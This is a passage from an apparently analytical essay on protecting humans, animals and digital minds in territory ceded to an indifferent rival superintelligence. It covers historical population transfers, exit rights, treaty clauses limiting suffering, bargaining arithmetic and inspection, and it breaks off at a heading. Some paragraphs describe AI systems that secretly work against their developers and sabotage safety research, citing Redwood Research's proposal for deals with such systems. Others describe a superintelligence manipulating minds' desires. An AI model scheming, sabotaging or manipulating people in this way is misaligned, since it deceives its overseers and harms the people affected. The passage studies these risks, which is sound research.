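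Transferring a file normally means copying it and then deleting the original. If the rival skips the deletion, one mind arrives safely and another, with the same memories and expectation of rescue, stays behind. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On that view, the mind left behind is a full additional victim, and rescuing the other does not help it. They say that software piracy involving digital minds can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

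How well the aligned side could prevent this depends on who controls the hardware before the handover. If the aligned side does, it can move the minds, then overwrite the storage or destroy the machines. Destroying the machines is safer, but the rival may have bargained for the data centre to get them, in which case the aligned side would have to replace them with blank ones. It would also have to be sure that the rival had not already stolen copies of the minds over a network.

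If the minds already run on the rival's hardware, the rival has to prove that it kept no copies of them. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a partial solution for small devices. A checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then tests whether the device still holds all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device with 100 gigabytes of memory can store 100 gigabytes of it only by overwriting everything else. The proof fails if the device has even a small drive that the checker doesn't know about, and a rival with a whole galaxy could hide a copy almost anywhere.

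Quantum encryption is another partial solution. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how to encrypt a message in quantum states so that the recipient can prove it has deleted the message without reading it. This works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The sender has to encrypt the message this way before handing it over, so the method could protect a stored mind that the rival had never been able to read, but it could not show that the rival had deleted a mind it had already been running.

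Paying the rival for each mind it releases could give it an incentive to create more captives. If copying takes few resources, the rival could make a million copies of one captive and sell them back one at a time. A single payment for the whole population would avoid that incentive, though the rival could still keep a copy for itself.

Messages, recordings and medical scans left in the territory could help the rival build a detailed model of someone who had moved away years earlier. Nobody knows how much information such a model would need to be sentient or to count as the same person. Destroying personal records before the handover would cost far less than moving a population, as would destroying stored embryos and tissue from which the rival could breed humans or animals.

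Evacuation does not protect minds that the rival creates later, because the rival needs only materials, energy and a design to make them, not the former inhabitants. The earlier illustration of a single star had 10<sup>16</sup> minds in agony. In that case, evacuating eight billion people beforehand would spare fewer than one person for every million minds that later suffered. Evacuation might even increase the number of created minds, because a rival that still needed human labour, or human subjects to study, would have a reason to build substitutes.

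### What happened to people who could leave

Human states have many times moved people out of ceded land or let them leave. In *Territorial Change, Effects of*, an encyclopedia entry on international law, Gleider Hernández explains that lawyers once regarded inhabitants as attached to the land, so their nationality changed automatically with its ruler. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some treaties began to include option clauses, which let residents keep their old nationality, usually on condition that they left. Hernández describes these clauses as rare exceptions.

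The best-known example of letting inhabitants leave ceded territory followed the Franco-Prussian War. France ceded Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in the Treaty of Frankfurt of May 1871. Residents born there could remain French if they made a declaration and moved to France by 1 October 1872, and they could keep any land they owned in the ceded territory. About 160,000 of the 1.5 million inhabitants made the declaration, but only about 50,000 of them moved in time. Germany treated the others as German. Residents had a real right to leave, but using it meant leaving behind their homes, their neighbours and often their livelihoods.

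The peace treaties after the First World War made options of nationality much more common. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germans over 18 who lived in land transferred to Poland had two years to choose German nationality and another year to move. They could keep their land and take their belongings with them without paying duty. A husband's choice covered his wife, and parents chose for children under 18. According to Hernández, most of the peace treaties also let some people who lived outside a state but shared its language or ethnicity choose its nationality, and districts such as Schleswig and Klagenfurt voted on which country to join.

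A right to leave could also become a duty to leave. In 1924, Poland and Germany agreed on deadlines for many people who had chosen German nationality to leave Poland, and thousands had to go the next year. Those who had chosen German nationality hoping to stay lost their homes.

The Greek-Turkish exchange of 1923 gave almost nobody a choice. A convention signed at Lausanne that January required Orthodox Christians in Turkey and Muslims in Greece to move to the other country, and barred them from returning without permission. Around 1.2 million Christians and more than 350,000 Muslims lost their homes. Most of the Christians had already fled the war and its massacres, so for them the convention mainly prevented their return. About 190,000 more Christians left Turkey under the convention. Religion alone determined who had to move, so Turkish-speaking Christians went to Greece and Greek-speaking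 Muslims from Crete went to Turkey, where many did not speak the main language.

The convention promised compensation for lost property, but valuing the property took years, and in 1930 the two governments settled the accounts largely between themselves. Many refugees never got back what they had lost. Greece, a country of about five million people, had to house the refugees in tents, theatres and churches, and disease killed many of them.

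Still, some of the people moved were arguably better off for having gone. The convention exempted over 100,000 Greeks in Istanbul and a similar number of Muslims in Western Thrace. After a pogrom in 1955 and mass expulsions in 1964, only a few thousand Greeks remain in Istanbul. The Muslim community in Western Thrace has had a difficult history too, but it is about as large as it was in 1923. Nobody could have known then that staying would turn out badly for the Greeks and tolerably for the Muslims. Forcing people to leave avoided that risk but caused certain and immediate loss.

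Hong Kong is the most recent large case. Before Britain returned the territory to China in 1997, it created British National (Overseas) status, or BN(O), which did not include the right to live in Britain. Britain did not open a visa route for BN(O) holders and their families until 31 January 2021, after China had imposed a national security law that Britain considered a breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration, the 1984 treaty governing the handover. Portugal was more generous in Macau and gave the inhabitants full Portuguese nationality, as Hernández notes.

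Britain had granted 187,552 BN(O) visas to people abroad by the end of June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people come to the UK via safe and legal (humanitarian) routes?* (2026). Annual grants fell from a peak of 86,439 in the year to March 2022 to 5,944 in the latest year. Another 54,284 grants went to people already in Britain, some of whom were extending an earlier visa, so adding the two totals would count some people twice. By the same date, 39,629 people had gained permanent settlement.

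Fewer people have moved than hold visas. The Migration Observatory's *Hong Kong BNOs living in the UK* cites an official estimate of 160,000 migrants between 2021 and 2025, which excludes people who left within a year. Hong Kong Watch, a campaign group, used Home Office counts of first arrivals, which had passed 166,300 by June 2025. In 2020 the British government thought about 5.2 million people might be eligible, including family members. Under 4% of them have received a visa from abroad. Many others wanted to stay or moved to another country, so the low percentage is not evidence that the rest were trapped.

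However, BN(O) status was open only to people with a connection to Hong Kong before the handover, and those who were children in 1997 depended on their parents to register them. Almost 29 years later, in February 2026, Britain changed the rules so that adult children of BN(O) holders could apply independently if they had been under 18 at the handover. The government expected the change to bring 26,000 more arrivals by 2031, according to a Migration Observatory briefing published in July. A right limited to people who were registered on a given date excludes those who come later.

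Britain shut others out because of what they had done under the new ruler. In September 2026 the Hong Kong news site METROHK, citing the British newspaper Metro, reported that since July the Home Office had refused visas to at least 12 people convicted over the 2019 protests. It based the refusals on their criminal records and cited Hong Kong court judgments. Some of the people with the strongest reason to leave could not use the route because the receiving country relied on the verdicts of the government they wanted to escape.

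Those who left Hong Kong for Britain faced several financial costs. Legit.ng's *UK Names 1 Category of Residents whose Children Can Now Get Settlement*, a Nigerian news report, gives the visa fee as £206 for 30 months or £285 for five years. The healthcare surcharge, which Britain set at £1,035 a year for an adult in 2024, is much larger. Visa holders generally can't claim benefits, and the Hong Kong authorities were still blocking their access to pension savings in September 2026, according to Migration Yorkshire's *Migration news roundup* (2026).

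The terms can also change after people have moved. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in November 2026 that BN(O) holders could still settle after five years, but would have to pass a harder English test and stricter criminal-record checks. Campaigners feared that the stricter checks would exclude people convicted of political offences, although the Home Office said it would keep some discretion over acts that are crimes abroad but not in Britain.

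### Whether a right to leave is protection enough

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas argues that a free society should let communities run their own affairs, even in illiberal ways, as long as members may leave. He pictures these communities as islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Their authority depends on members going along with it, and he worries more about a central power forcing people to act against their consciences than about oppression within a community. He accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, including children. He also holds that people can be free to leave even when leaving means giving up a great deal.

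In ceded territory, this view would replace most of a long list of protections with an open border. An observer can check whether people are crossing a border far more easily than whether they are suffering inside it, and the two sides would not have to agree on what a good life is. A ruler that might lose its inhabitants also has a reason to treat them better.

That last advantage depends on the ruler needing the inhabitants. A rival that can manufacture workers loses little when some of them leave, so the threat of departure gives it no reason to improve. A rival that does need particular inhabitants has a strong motive to stop them from leaving. Kukathas also imagines many islands and no overwhelming power, whereas a settlement between two superintelligences would leave each region with one immensely strong ruler. His argument for tolerating communities is weaker when nobody inside a community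 could ever resist its ruler.

Susan Moller Okin criticized the reliance on exit in a 2002 article in *Ethics*, arguing that the people a community treats worst are often the least able to leave it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early, and grow up believing that no other life is open to them. Many women also do not want to leave their families and religion, and a right to leave is a poor substitute for fair treatment within the group. Unequal exit can make things worse for those who stay, because members who can credibly threaten to leave have more influence over how the group is run.

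Under the treaty clauses after 1918, a husband in practice chose his wife's nationality. Poverty also limited choice, since permission to leave was of little use to a family that could not afford to start again. The philosopher Brian Barry offered a partial remedy in *Culture and Equality* (2001) by separating losses that inevitably come with leaving a group, such as the loss of its company, from losses that the group has no right to impose, such as blocked pensions. A settlement could forbid the second kind and make the aligned side pay for transport and housing, but it could do little for people who would have to leave their parents behind.

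Kukathas replies that someone must decide when an upbringing is too harsh or a belief too deeply instilled, and that a body powerful enough to decide this everywhere may itself become the oppressor. This is a fair worry about an aligned superintelligence. But infants, most animals and many digital minds cannot ask to leave, so an open border protects them only if someone else may act on their behalf.

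### Leaving a ruler that can shape wants

Human communities influence what their members want through upbringing and social pressure, but some members rebel anyway. A superintelligence might control its inhabitants' desires much more reliably. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that powerful AIs may find humans easy to persuade, and that operators could directly reprogram the goals of digital minds. If a mind has exact copies, the rival could also try a different argument on each of a thousand copies, see which one made a copy give up the idea of leaving, and use that argument on all the others.

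Under such a ruler, an open border that nobody crossed would be weak evidence that the inhabitants were content. A useful right to leave would have to include a chance to decide somewhere the rival could not interfere. Each inhabitant might regularly spend time in the aligned side's territory and choose there whether to return. Treaties like that of 1871 made staying the default and put the burden on those who wanted to leave. Reversing the default would make more sense here, so that people went back only if they asked to.

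The intervals between visits would have to suit the inhabitants. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human mind would need a visit about every nine hours to match annual visits to a human.

Moving a mind away would not undo changes that the rival had already made to it. As one safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind examine later changes and approve or veto them. The aligned side could keep a copy of each mind from before the handover, wake it at intervals, and ask whether it endorsed what its counterpart had become. This would need the mind's consent, since the saved copy would also be a person, with its own claim to a decent life after answering. The copy might also reject a good change simply because it was unfamiliar. The method fails for minds that the rival designed from the start, because they have no earlier state that it did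 not shape.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest "guardian AIs" to protect people from extreme persuasion. The aligned side would presumably supply them, and the rival could complain that they were luring its inhabitants away. The complaint would have some merit, because an aligned superintelligence could also talk people into almost anything. The guardians would therefore need to inform inhabitants about life on both sides without pressing them to choose one, though it is hard to say how anyone would check that.

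Even perfect information would not help a mind built to want its own misery. Bostrom and Shulman say that people should avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. The same reasoning supports removing such a mind from the rival's territory even if it says it wants to stay, though whoever removes it would need some evidence of its misery beyond what it says.

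The aligned side would also have to accept everyone who chose to leave, rather than rely on the rival's courts or records as Britain did with the convicted protesters. But the rival could abuse an unlimited promise by creating billions of minds designed to want to leave, so that the aligned side used up its resources looking after them. The aligned side could keep such a promise only if the settlement also limited how many minds the rival may create.

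## Writing terms that forbid suffering

The aligned side cannot evacuate minds that do not exist yet, so to protect them it has to get the rival to accept limits on which minds it creates and how it treats them. A rival that gives suffering no weight has no moral reason to agree, but it may agree in exchange for something it wants.

### Paying a party that does not care

*Moral Trade*, a philosophy paper on bargains between people with different moral views, gives the example of Victoria and Paul. Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul thinks they don't matter morally but worries about poverty. Paul stops eating meat, and in return Victoria donates 1% of her income each year to charities that fight poverty. Neither would have done so without the trade, and both think it makes the world better.

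In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies this idea to the division of space. He imagines groups with different values sharing out the stars. Many of these groups want to run learning programs with parts that suffer, and he compares those parts to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people harmed by a factory's smoke could pay the owner to stop, provided that bargaining cost little. Similarly, groups that want less suffering could give the others some of the stars and planets they would otherwise expect to control. In exchange, the others would use painless algorithms that take slightly more resources to run.

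Another of Tomasik's examples is closer to a protection clause. A robotics company trains its machines with a method that works extremely well but hurts them. Campaigners want to ban the method, and after a long fight the legislature allows it only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the method for its most important work, and most of the suffering stops.

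Three years later, Gloor argued that preventing the worst outcomes should be a goal in its own right. A very good future requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, choose the right values and avoid many technical mistakes. Avoiding a few terrible futures should be easier, and people with very different values could support it. He called measures of this kind "fail-safe". A protection clause fits the description because its purpose is only to keep the rival's territory from being terrible, not to make it good. But Gloor was writing about AI systems that humans were still designing, so programmers could build his measures in, whereas the aligned side would have to negotiate for them.

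Forethought's 2025 essay on bargaining between value systems helps explain when such a negotiation should succeed. Trade works well when the same resources can satisfy both parties almost completely, and badly when each party wants to use the same matter for something different and values every extra unit as much as the last. A rival that wants to prove theorems and an aligned side that wants no suffering can trade well, because the rival can prove its theorems without causing suffering.

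### What current proposals count as harmless

Proposals for deals with misaligned AI already contain a rough version of a protection clause. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. The developer would pay for actions such as revealing misalignment or ceasing to sabotage safety research. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI, and the AI could spend it however it liked as long as the spending did no harm.

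Under the proposal, humans can bargain with an AI that wants a lot, but not with one that wants them to do things they find deeply abhorrent. Redwood Research guesses that most AI goals would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them, so the main obstacle would usually be the amount of resources a deal would require.

However, the proposal does not define "harmful", and some of its examples of spending could cause suffering. The AI might use its money to run copies of itself in a data centre with particular inputs, or to launch self-replicating space probes. If the copies could suffer, or if the probes built workers that could, the payment would fund the kind of suffering that people fear in ceded territory. A request for scientific simulations might likewise involve simulating millions of people. Limiting payment to uses that do not increase the risk of an AI takeover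 would not rule out any of these.

Trustees could refuse a suspicious purchase, but no one would have to approve the rival's spending inside its own territory, so the settlement has to define harm in advance. There are at least five ways to do this.

### Banning listed acts

The simplest clause lists forbidden acts. It could start with the acts that Bostrom and Shulman say someone could commit unseen inside a computer: imprisoning digital minds, severely mistreating them, copying them against their will, manipulating them or murdering them. Most rivals would give up little by accepting a ban on these acts, because they could usually reach the same goals in other ways.

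A clause that lists forbidden acts is weak because it leaves out other ways to cause suffering. If the list forbids deleting a mind, the rival can slow the mind to one thought a century, and if it forbids electric shocks, the rival can use fear instead. Even a superintelligence with no wish to do harm would choose a harmful act missing from the list whenever that act used the fewest resources of those still allowed.

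The UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, shows that a careful definition can still leave out a lot of suffering. Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person for a purpose such as getting a confession, punishing, intimidating or discriminating. A public official must inflict it, instigate it or at least acquiesce in it. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

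Nearly all the suffering that an indifferent rival might cause would fall outside this definition. If the rival made workers that suffer because that design is slightly more efficient, their pain would not serve any purpose like those listed, and the rival might not intend it. Animals are not persons in law, and a court might say the same of digital minds. It is unclear who would count as a public official in a territory with one ruler and no government. The rival would also write the territory's laws, so it could make any punishment lawful.

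The drafters had good reasons for these limits, since they were writing about abuse by states and could leave private violence to ordinary criminal law. But governments have exploited the wording. In a 2002 memo on interrogation, withdrawn in 2004, the US Justice Department interpreted the American law that implements the convention. It concluded that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain might still lack the required intent if pain was not his objective. The second argument would excuse almost everything that an indifferent superintelligence does.

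A settlement could close most of these gaps by leaving out any conditions about intention, purpose, official status or species. Instead of listing forbidden acts, the clause would then limit suffering itself by forbidding the rival to cause or allow severe suffering in any sentient being for any reason.

### Banning suffering above a threshold

A threshold covers methods nobody has thought of, because it applies however the suffering is caused. It also has some support in moral philosophy. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues from intuitively plausible principles that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can make up for it. If that is right, a clause that eliminates only the deepest suffering removes the part of the harm that nothing else in the settlement could offset.

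Drafting the threshold is much harder. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls one obstacle the "metric problem". A testable theory of suffering would need to identify the smallest units of suffering and how to tell where one episode ends and another begins. Without that knowledge, the two sides can't say what the threshold measures.

Even with a good unit, the rival could evade the limit. Bostrom and Shulman note that the quantity of experience can grow through more individuals, more repetitions or a longer subjective duration. If a clause allowed each mind at most one hour of severe pain in its life, the rival could end each mind after 59 minutes of pain and start a new one. If the clause instead capped the total for the whole territory, the rival could concentrate all the permitted pain in a few minds. The settlement would need both limits, with time measured as the mind experiences it.

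A clause that bans only severe suffering would allow any amount of suffering just below its threshold. With 10<sup>16</sup> minds in the territory, constant moderate misery could easily be worse than a few cases of agony. However, the clause should be fairly easy for the rival to accept, because it would have to give up only designs that depend on severe pain.

### Banning the creation of sentient beings

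A stricter clause would forbid the rival from creating any being that can feel. The closest existing proposal is in Metzinger (2021). *Artificial Suffering* contains his call for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can calculate the size of this risk because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering. He would also require governments and researchers to study the problem, and the ban could end early or continue after 2050 depending on what they learned.

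Metzinger's account of suffering suggests a way to narrow the ban. He proposes four conditions, all of which a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that an experience can feel like its own.
- Some of its states are ones that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as directly real and cannot step back from them.

A designer can prevent suffering by blocking any one of these conditions. For example, a conscious machine might register damage and frustrated wishes as facts about a system without experiencing them as happening to itself. The rival could then have conscious workers that do not suffer. Metzinger cites a suggestion by Agarwal and Edelman that such minds would need more computing power, and thinks this may be why evolution has rarely produced them. He does not claim that a system meeting all four conditions must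 suffer, and the account could be wrong. A clause based on it would fail if some unfamiliar mind could suffer without, say, a model of itself.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and that the moratorium is unsound as he formulated it. If the moratorium is mistaken, researchers might lose decades of useful work. A mistaken ban in a settlement would do less harm. If machines cannot be conscious at all, the rival gives up nothing by promising not to make conscious ones, although it must still accept inspections and avoid designs that merely look suspicious.

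Another objection is that a ban on sentience prevents good lives as well as bad ones. Forethought notes that many views in population ethics consider it good to create sufficiently happy lives. On those views, a galaxy without sentient beings is a great loss. But an indifferent rival would create happy lives only by accident, and the aligned side could create as many as it liked in its own territory. The objection is much stronger if the rival wants sentient company, like the AIs in *AI 2027* that breed human-like creatures. The settlement could let such a rival create minds whose design the aligned side had examined.

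The word "create" is also hard to define. If it included births, the ban would prevent humans left in the territory from having children, but if it did not, the rival could breed people or animals instead of programming minds. The clause might exempt only children whose parents freely choose to have them, but the rival may be able to influence that choice. If the rival is itself sentient, a strict ban would also stop it from making copies or improved versions of itself, and it would probably refuse those terms. Exempting its copies would give it a reason to describe every worker it creates as a copy.

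### Allowing only approved computations

The clauses so far let the rival do whatever they do not forbid. The settlement could instead let it run only computations that both sides have examined and approved. Nobody would then have to predict every kind of mind that might suffer, because an unfamiliar program would be illegal until someone showed that it was safe. Gloor suggests a similar safeguard for AI design, in which a simpler "backup goal" takes over if the main one fails certain safety criteria. In the settlement, the backup would be to stop the program.

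An approved list can still contain mistakes. Two programs that are harmless separately might form a mind when connected. Approving a general-purpose computer would rule nothing out, since it can run any program, including a mind. Even approving a particular program may not be enough if the right input can make it simulate a person in detail. The list would have to cover programs, the connections between them, and their inputs.

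Almost any rival would lose more from this clause than from any other. A superintelligence benefits from having new ideas, and some of those ideas will be new computations, so few rivals would agree to ask permission before thinking. Yet Bostrom and Shulman accept that rules against mind crime may need to restrict what happens entirely within an AI's private thought.

Distance makes the problem worse. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Milky Way, which is 100,000 light-years wide, could complete one round of central decision-making about every 100,000 years. For the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, a round would take 110 million years. A rival could not wait that long for approval of a new program, so the two sides would need either local committees throughout the territory or a complete list before the first probes left.

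A local committee could also grant exceptions. The committee in Tomasik's story about the robotics company approved painful methods when the need was great enough, and the aligned side would have to decide whether any of the rival's needs could be that great. Bostrom and Shulman allow that limited harm to a digital character might be justified if similar treatment of a human or animal would be justified. They expect fewer such cases, because it may be easier to design digital minds that do the same work without suffering.

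### Guaranteeing a minimum of welfare

Humans who remained in ceded territory could starve even if the rival created no new minds and ran no unapproved programs. A guaranteed minimum of welfare would address such neglect directly. For humans, it would cover food, air, medical care and some freedom, while a digital mind might need computing time and protection from unwanted changes. Bostrom and Shulman want society to regulate the creation of AI minds so that neither bad treatment nor a mind's own constitution keeps it from having an adequately good life. They suggest an equivalent of child protective services.

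A minimum standard of welfare is only as good as the two sides' understanding of what is good for each kind of inhabitant, and they may not know what is good for an unfamiliar mind. In one of the scenarios that Gloor calls "near misses", an AI has instructions to create certain beings under conditions meant to be good for them, but an error makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures.

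The safest wording would guarantee good conditions to any being that exists and give the rival no reward for making more. But the rival could comply most easily by having no inhabitants, so the clause would also have to forbid killing them.

The burden on the rival depends on how many inhabitants it must look after. Eight billion humans would need a negligible part of a galaxy's resources, though possibly most of a ceded continent's. If the rival wanted 10<sup>16</sup> workers, a decent life for each could require a large share of its resources, which would give it a reason to build workers that can't feel.

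Clauses that look similar on paper treat particular cases very differently:

| Clause | Worker whose design makes it suffer | Simulated evolution with sentient animals | Humans whose farmland the rival ruins | Happy digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed acts | Allows, unless listed | Allows, unless listed | Allows, unless listed | Allows |
| Suffering threshold | Forbids if severe | Forbids if severe | Forbids once they suffer severely | Allows |
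| No new sentient beings | Forbids | Forbids | Allows | Forbids |
| Approved computations | Forbids, barring mistakes | Forbids, barring mistakes | Allows | Forbids, unless approved |
| Minimum welfare | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

The guaranteed minimum gives the best answer in every column, but it is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing how well each mind's life is going. A ban on new sentient beings requires knowing only whether a mind can feel, though that is already hard. A sensible combination would guarantee a minimum to inhabitants present at the handover, whose needs are fairly well understood, and forbid the rival to create new sentient beings.

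### Whether wild animals would be covered

Most wild animal suffering comes from hunger, parasites, cold and predators rather than from anything people or AIs do. A list of forbidden acts would therefore miss nearly all of this suffering, as would a threshold that counted only suffering the rival causes. If the threshold also counted suffering the rival allows, the rival would have to manage or remove every ecosystem in its territory.

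The rival might also spread wild animals to places that never had them. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes two ways an expanding civilisation could do this. It might deliberately make planets habitable because it values life or enjoys nature, or it might fail to clean its spacecraft and carry microbes to another planet, where over an immense period they could evolve into animals that can suffer. An indifferent rival wouldn't value nature, but it could easily be careless. A duty to sterilise spacecraft would burden it very little and might prevent billions of years of animal suffering.

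Animals already in the territory are a harder case because humans disagree about what to do with wild nature. Tomasik imagines a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, and values defeat at 0, so the expected value for each is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. Robots that feel no pain, or simulations that skip the painful parts, could replace some of the rest. Each side might value this compromise at about 60.

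A rival could fairly ask why it should meet a standard that humans do not meet on Earth. One answer is that humans value wild nature for itself and so lose something when they interfere with it, while an indifferent rival would give up only the resources the work requires. That answer will not satisfy a deep ecologist, who would want the clause to protect the ecosystem from the rival and leave the predators alone. The aligned side would have to resolve this disagreement among its own people before it could draft a clause on wild animals.

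### Who speaks for the inhabitants

Tomasik says that the parties with the most power in a bargain get the most of what they want, whatever people think about fairness. Inhabitants who have no power therefore get only what one of the two parties chooses to obtain for them.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines a deal in which the United States and China would divide future resources before either knows which will come out ahead. Its basic argument for such agreements is that all the parties expect to gain and nobody else is hurt. The second claim fails if the territory has inhabitants who had no part in the deal.

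People in this position have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Forethought's earlier essay observes that chickens can't do any of this, and that someone could design digital minds never to complain. Minds that don't exist yet can't do it either. Metzinger notes that future self-conscious machines have no representation in any country's political process, and that no ethics committee or political party systematically represents them.

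Whether the aligned superintelligence would represent these beings depends on whose interests its makers included. Moret discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligence would do what humans would want if they knew more and had longer to think. In its standard form, the proposal includes only the wishes of humans alive at the time. Moret compares this to consulting only men, which would protect women only to the extent that men, after reflection, cared about them. Animals and digital minds would depend on humans in the same way, and the history of factory farming gives little reason for confidence that humans would protect them.

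Defenders of the standard proposal reply that if animals matter, humans will realise it after enough reflection, and the superintelligence will act accordingly. Moret answers that this might not happen, and that even a small chance of failure is too much when it could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Another objection is that humans have little reason to build a machine that cares more about animals than they do. As a compromise, a settlement could leave the superintelligence's goals alone and give the territory's inhabitants a separate representative in the negotiations.

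The foundation that Redwood Research proposes could serve as a model, although its trustees would represent misaligned AI systems. It would rely partly on legal duties and partly on choosing trustees who care about the task, because the law is not designed for such clients. One precedent for representing something that can't speak is the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017. Two people speak for the river, one nominated by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes.

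Trustees could not simply take instructions from a majority of inhabitants, because the rival could mass-produce minds that agreed with it. They would have to judge what each group needed, and those needs could conflict. For example, humans in the territory might want the freedom to have children, while a strict ban on creating anyone might be in the interests of future minds.

It is also unclear how much power the trustees should have. If they could only advise, they would be easy to ignore when a deal was close. If they could veto the whole settlement, they might force a war that would also harm the inhabitants. It might be better to give them part of the aligned side's territory to trade on the inhabitants' behalf. How much they would need depends on how much territory the rival would demand for accepting the clause.

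### What a clause would cost

Suppose the rival would accept a share *s* of all territory if there were no protection clause, and the clause costs it a fraction *c* of its output, meaning whatever it uses the territory to produce. A share *S* then gives it only *S*(1 − *c*). To be no worse off, it needs

*S* = *s* / (1 − *c*).

A rival that would have accepted 30% of the territory needs about 30.3% if the clause reduces its output by 1%, and 37.5% if the clause reduces it by 20%. Gloor considers an AI that fills space with happy simulations and cooperates with people who want less suffering. He gives 15% as an illustration, not an estimate, of the most it might lose by eliminating most incidental suffering. With a 15% loss, the rival would need 35.3%.

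An indifferent rival is dangerous because it would accept suffering workers for even a tiny gain in efficiency, but this also means that a tiny concession should persuade it to use other workers. Trading resources could require even less sacrifice, because each side can give up what it values less. In one of Tomasik's examples, an AI that makes paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while people who run happy simulations need the energy of stars. This would not work as well with a rival that wants computing power, since it would want the stars too.

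A rival that dislikes risk may have a lot of room to compromise. In Forethought's example of the United States and China, each side has a 50% chance of winning 10,000 units of resources and a 50% chance of ending up with 1. Each cares about proportional gains, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each side therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000. By the same arithmetic, one side could accept a clause that reduced its output from an even split by up to 98% and be no worse off than if it had gambled.

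Tomasik also describes the opposite kind of agent, which values each additional resource more the more it already has. If doubling its territory quadrupled the territory's value to it, the agent would refuse a guaranteed share below 71% in favor of a 50% chance of everything. It would therefore reject a clause that cut its output by more than 29%, even if the aligned side gave up all the territory. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

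The compensation for a ban on suffering becomes prohibitive when suffering is part of what the rival wants. Gloor's examples of AI gone wrong include one built by people who want to punish a group they hate. If punishment made up 70% of the output of a rival entitled to 30% of the territory, compensating it for a complete ban would take all the territory in existence. Above 70%, even that would not be enough. Such a rival might also refuse to give up its goal for any amount of territory. Tomasik cites research suggesting that offering people money to give up a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise, though they will sometimes trade one sacred value for another. Redwood Research excludes this kind of AI from its deals.

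Between these extremes, how much a rival loses depends on how well the clause fits its goals. A rival that wanted human-like companions would lose almost everything under a ban on new sentient beings, but might lose little under a guaranteed minimum level of welfare if it did not care whether its companions were happy.

The aligned side has to weigh what it gives up for a clause against the suffering that the clause prevents. The next table makes this comparison for a rival that would accept 30 of 100 units without a clause. The figures for what each clause requires the aligned side to give up, and for each clause's effects, are invented. The last two columns show the settlement's value to the aligned side if that side counts the suffering in an unprotected unit as a loss of half a unit, as in the earlier example, or of five units.

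| Clause | Output lost | Suffering prevented | Rival's share | Value if suffering counts 0.5 | Value if suffering counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30.0 | 55.0 | −80.0 |
| Listed acts | 1% | 50% | 30.3 | 62.1 | −6.1 |
| No new sentient beings | 2% | 90% | 30.6 | 67.9 | 54.1 |
| Approved computations | 20% | 99% | 37.5 | 62.3 | 60.6 |

With approved computations, the aligned side keeps 62.5 units and subtracts 0.2 for the suffering that remains. The approved-computations clause is worse than the ban on new sentient beings if the suffering in each unprotected unit counts as half a unit of loss, but better if it counts as five. Someone who thinks that suffering matters far more than lost territory should therefore be willing to give up more territory for the stricter clause. In general, if the suffering in an unprotected unit counts as *w* units of loss and a clause prevents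 a fraction *r* of it, the clause is worth including as long as *c* is less than *rw*/(1 + *w*). For a clause that prevents all suffering, the limit is a third of the rival's output when *w* is 0.5 and five sixths when *w* is 5.

This also suggests how much territory the inhabitants' trustees would need. If they held 5 of the aligned side's 70 units, they could trade them for any clause that reduced the rival's output by up to about 14%.

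These figures hold only if the rival complies. If the rival took 37.5 units in return for running only approved computations and then ignored the list, the settlement would be worth 43.75 to the aligned side when suffering counts for half a unit, compared with 55 without the clause. The aligned side would need to be at least 61% sure of compliance for the clause to be worthwhile. For the ban on new sentient beings, 7% would be enough. The approved-computations clause also gives the rival more reason to cheat, because breaking it would raise the rival's output by a quarter, while breaking the ban would raise it by only 2%.

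## Checking for suffering inside the territory

A protection clause isn't worth making concessions for if the rival can break it undetected. To check compliance, an inspector would have to learn what the rival's machines were computing, whether any of those computations were sentient, and whether the sentient ones were suffering. Each answer depends on the one before. Even a perfect test for suffering is useless if the inspector can't read the program, and reading it reveals little without some idea of which programs can feel.

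An inspector could visit, examine and count the humans and animals in the territory, but minds that exist only inside the rival's computers are much harder to check.

### What heat reveals

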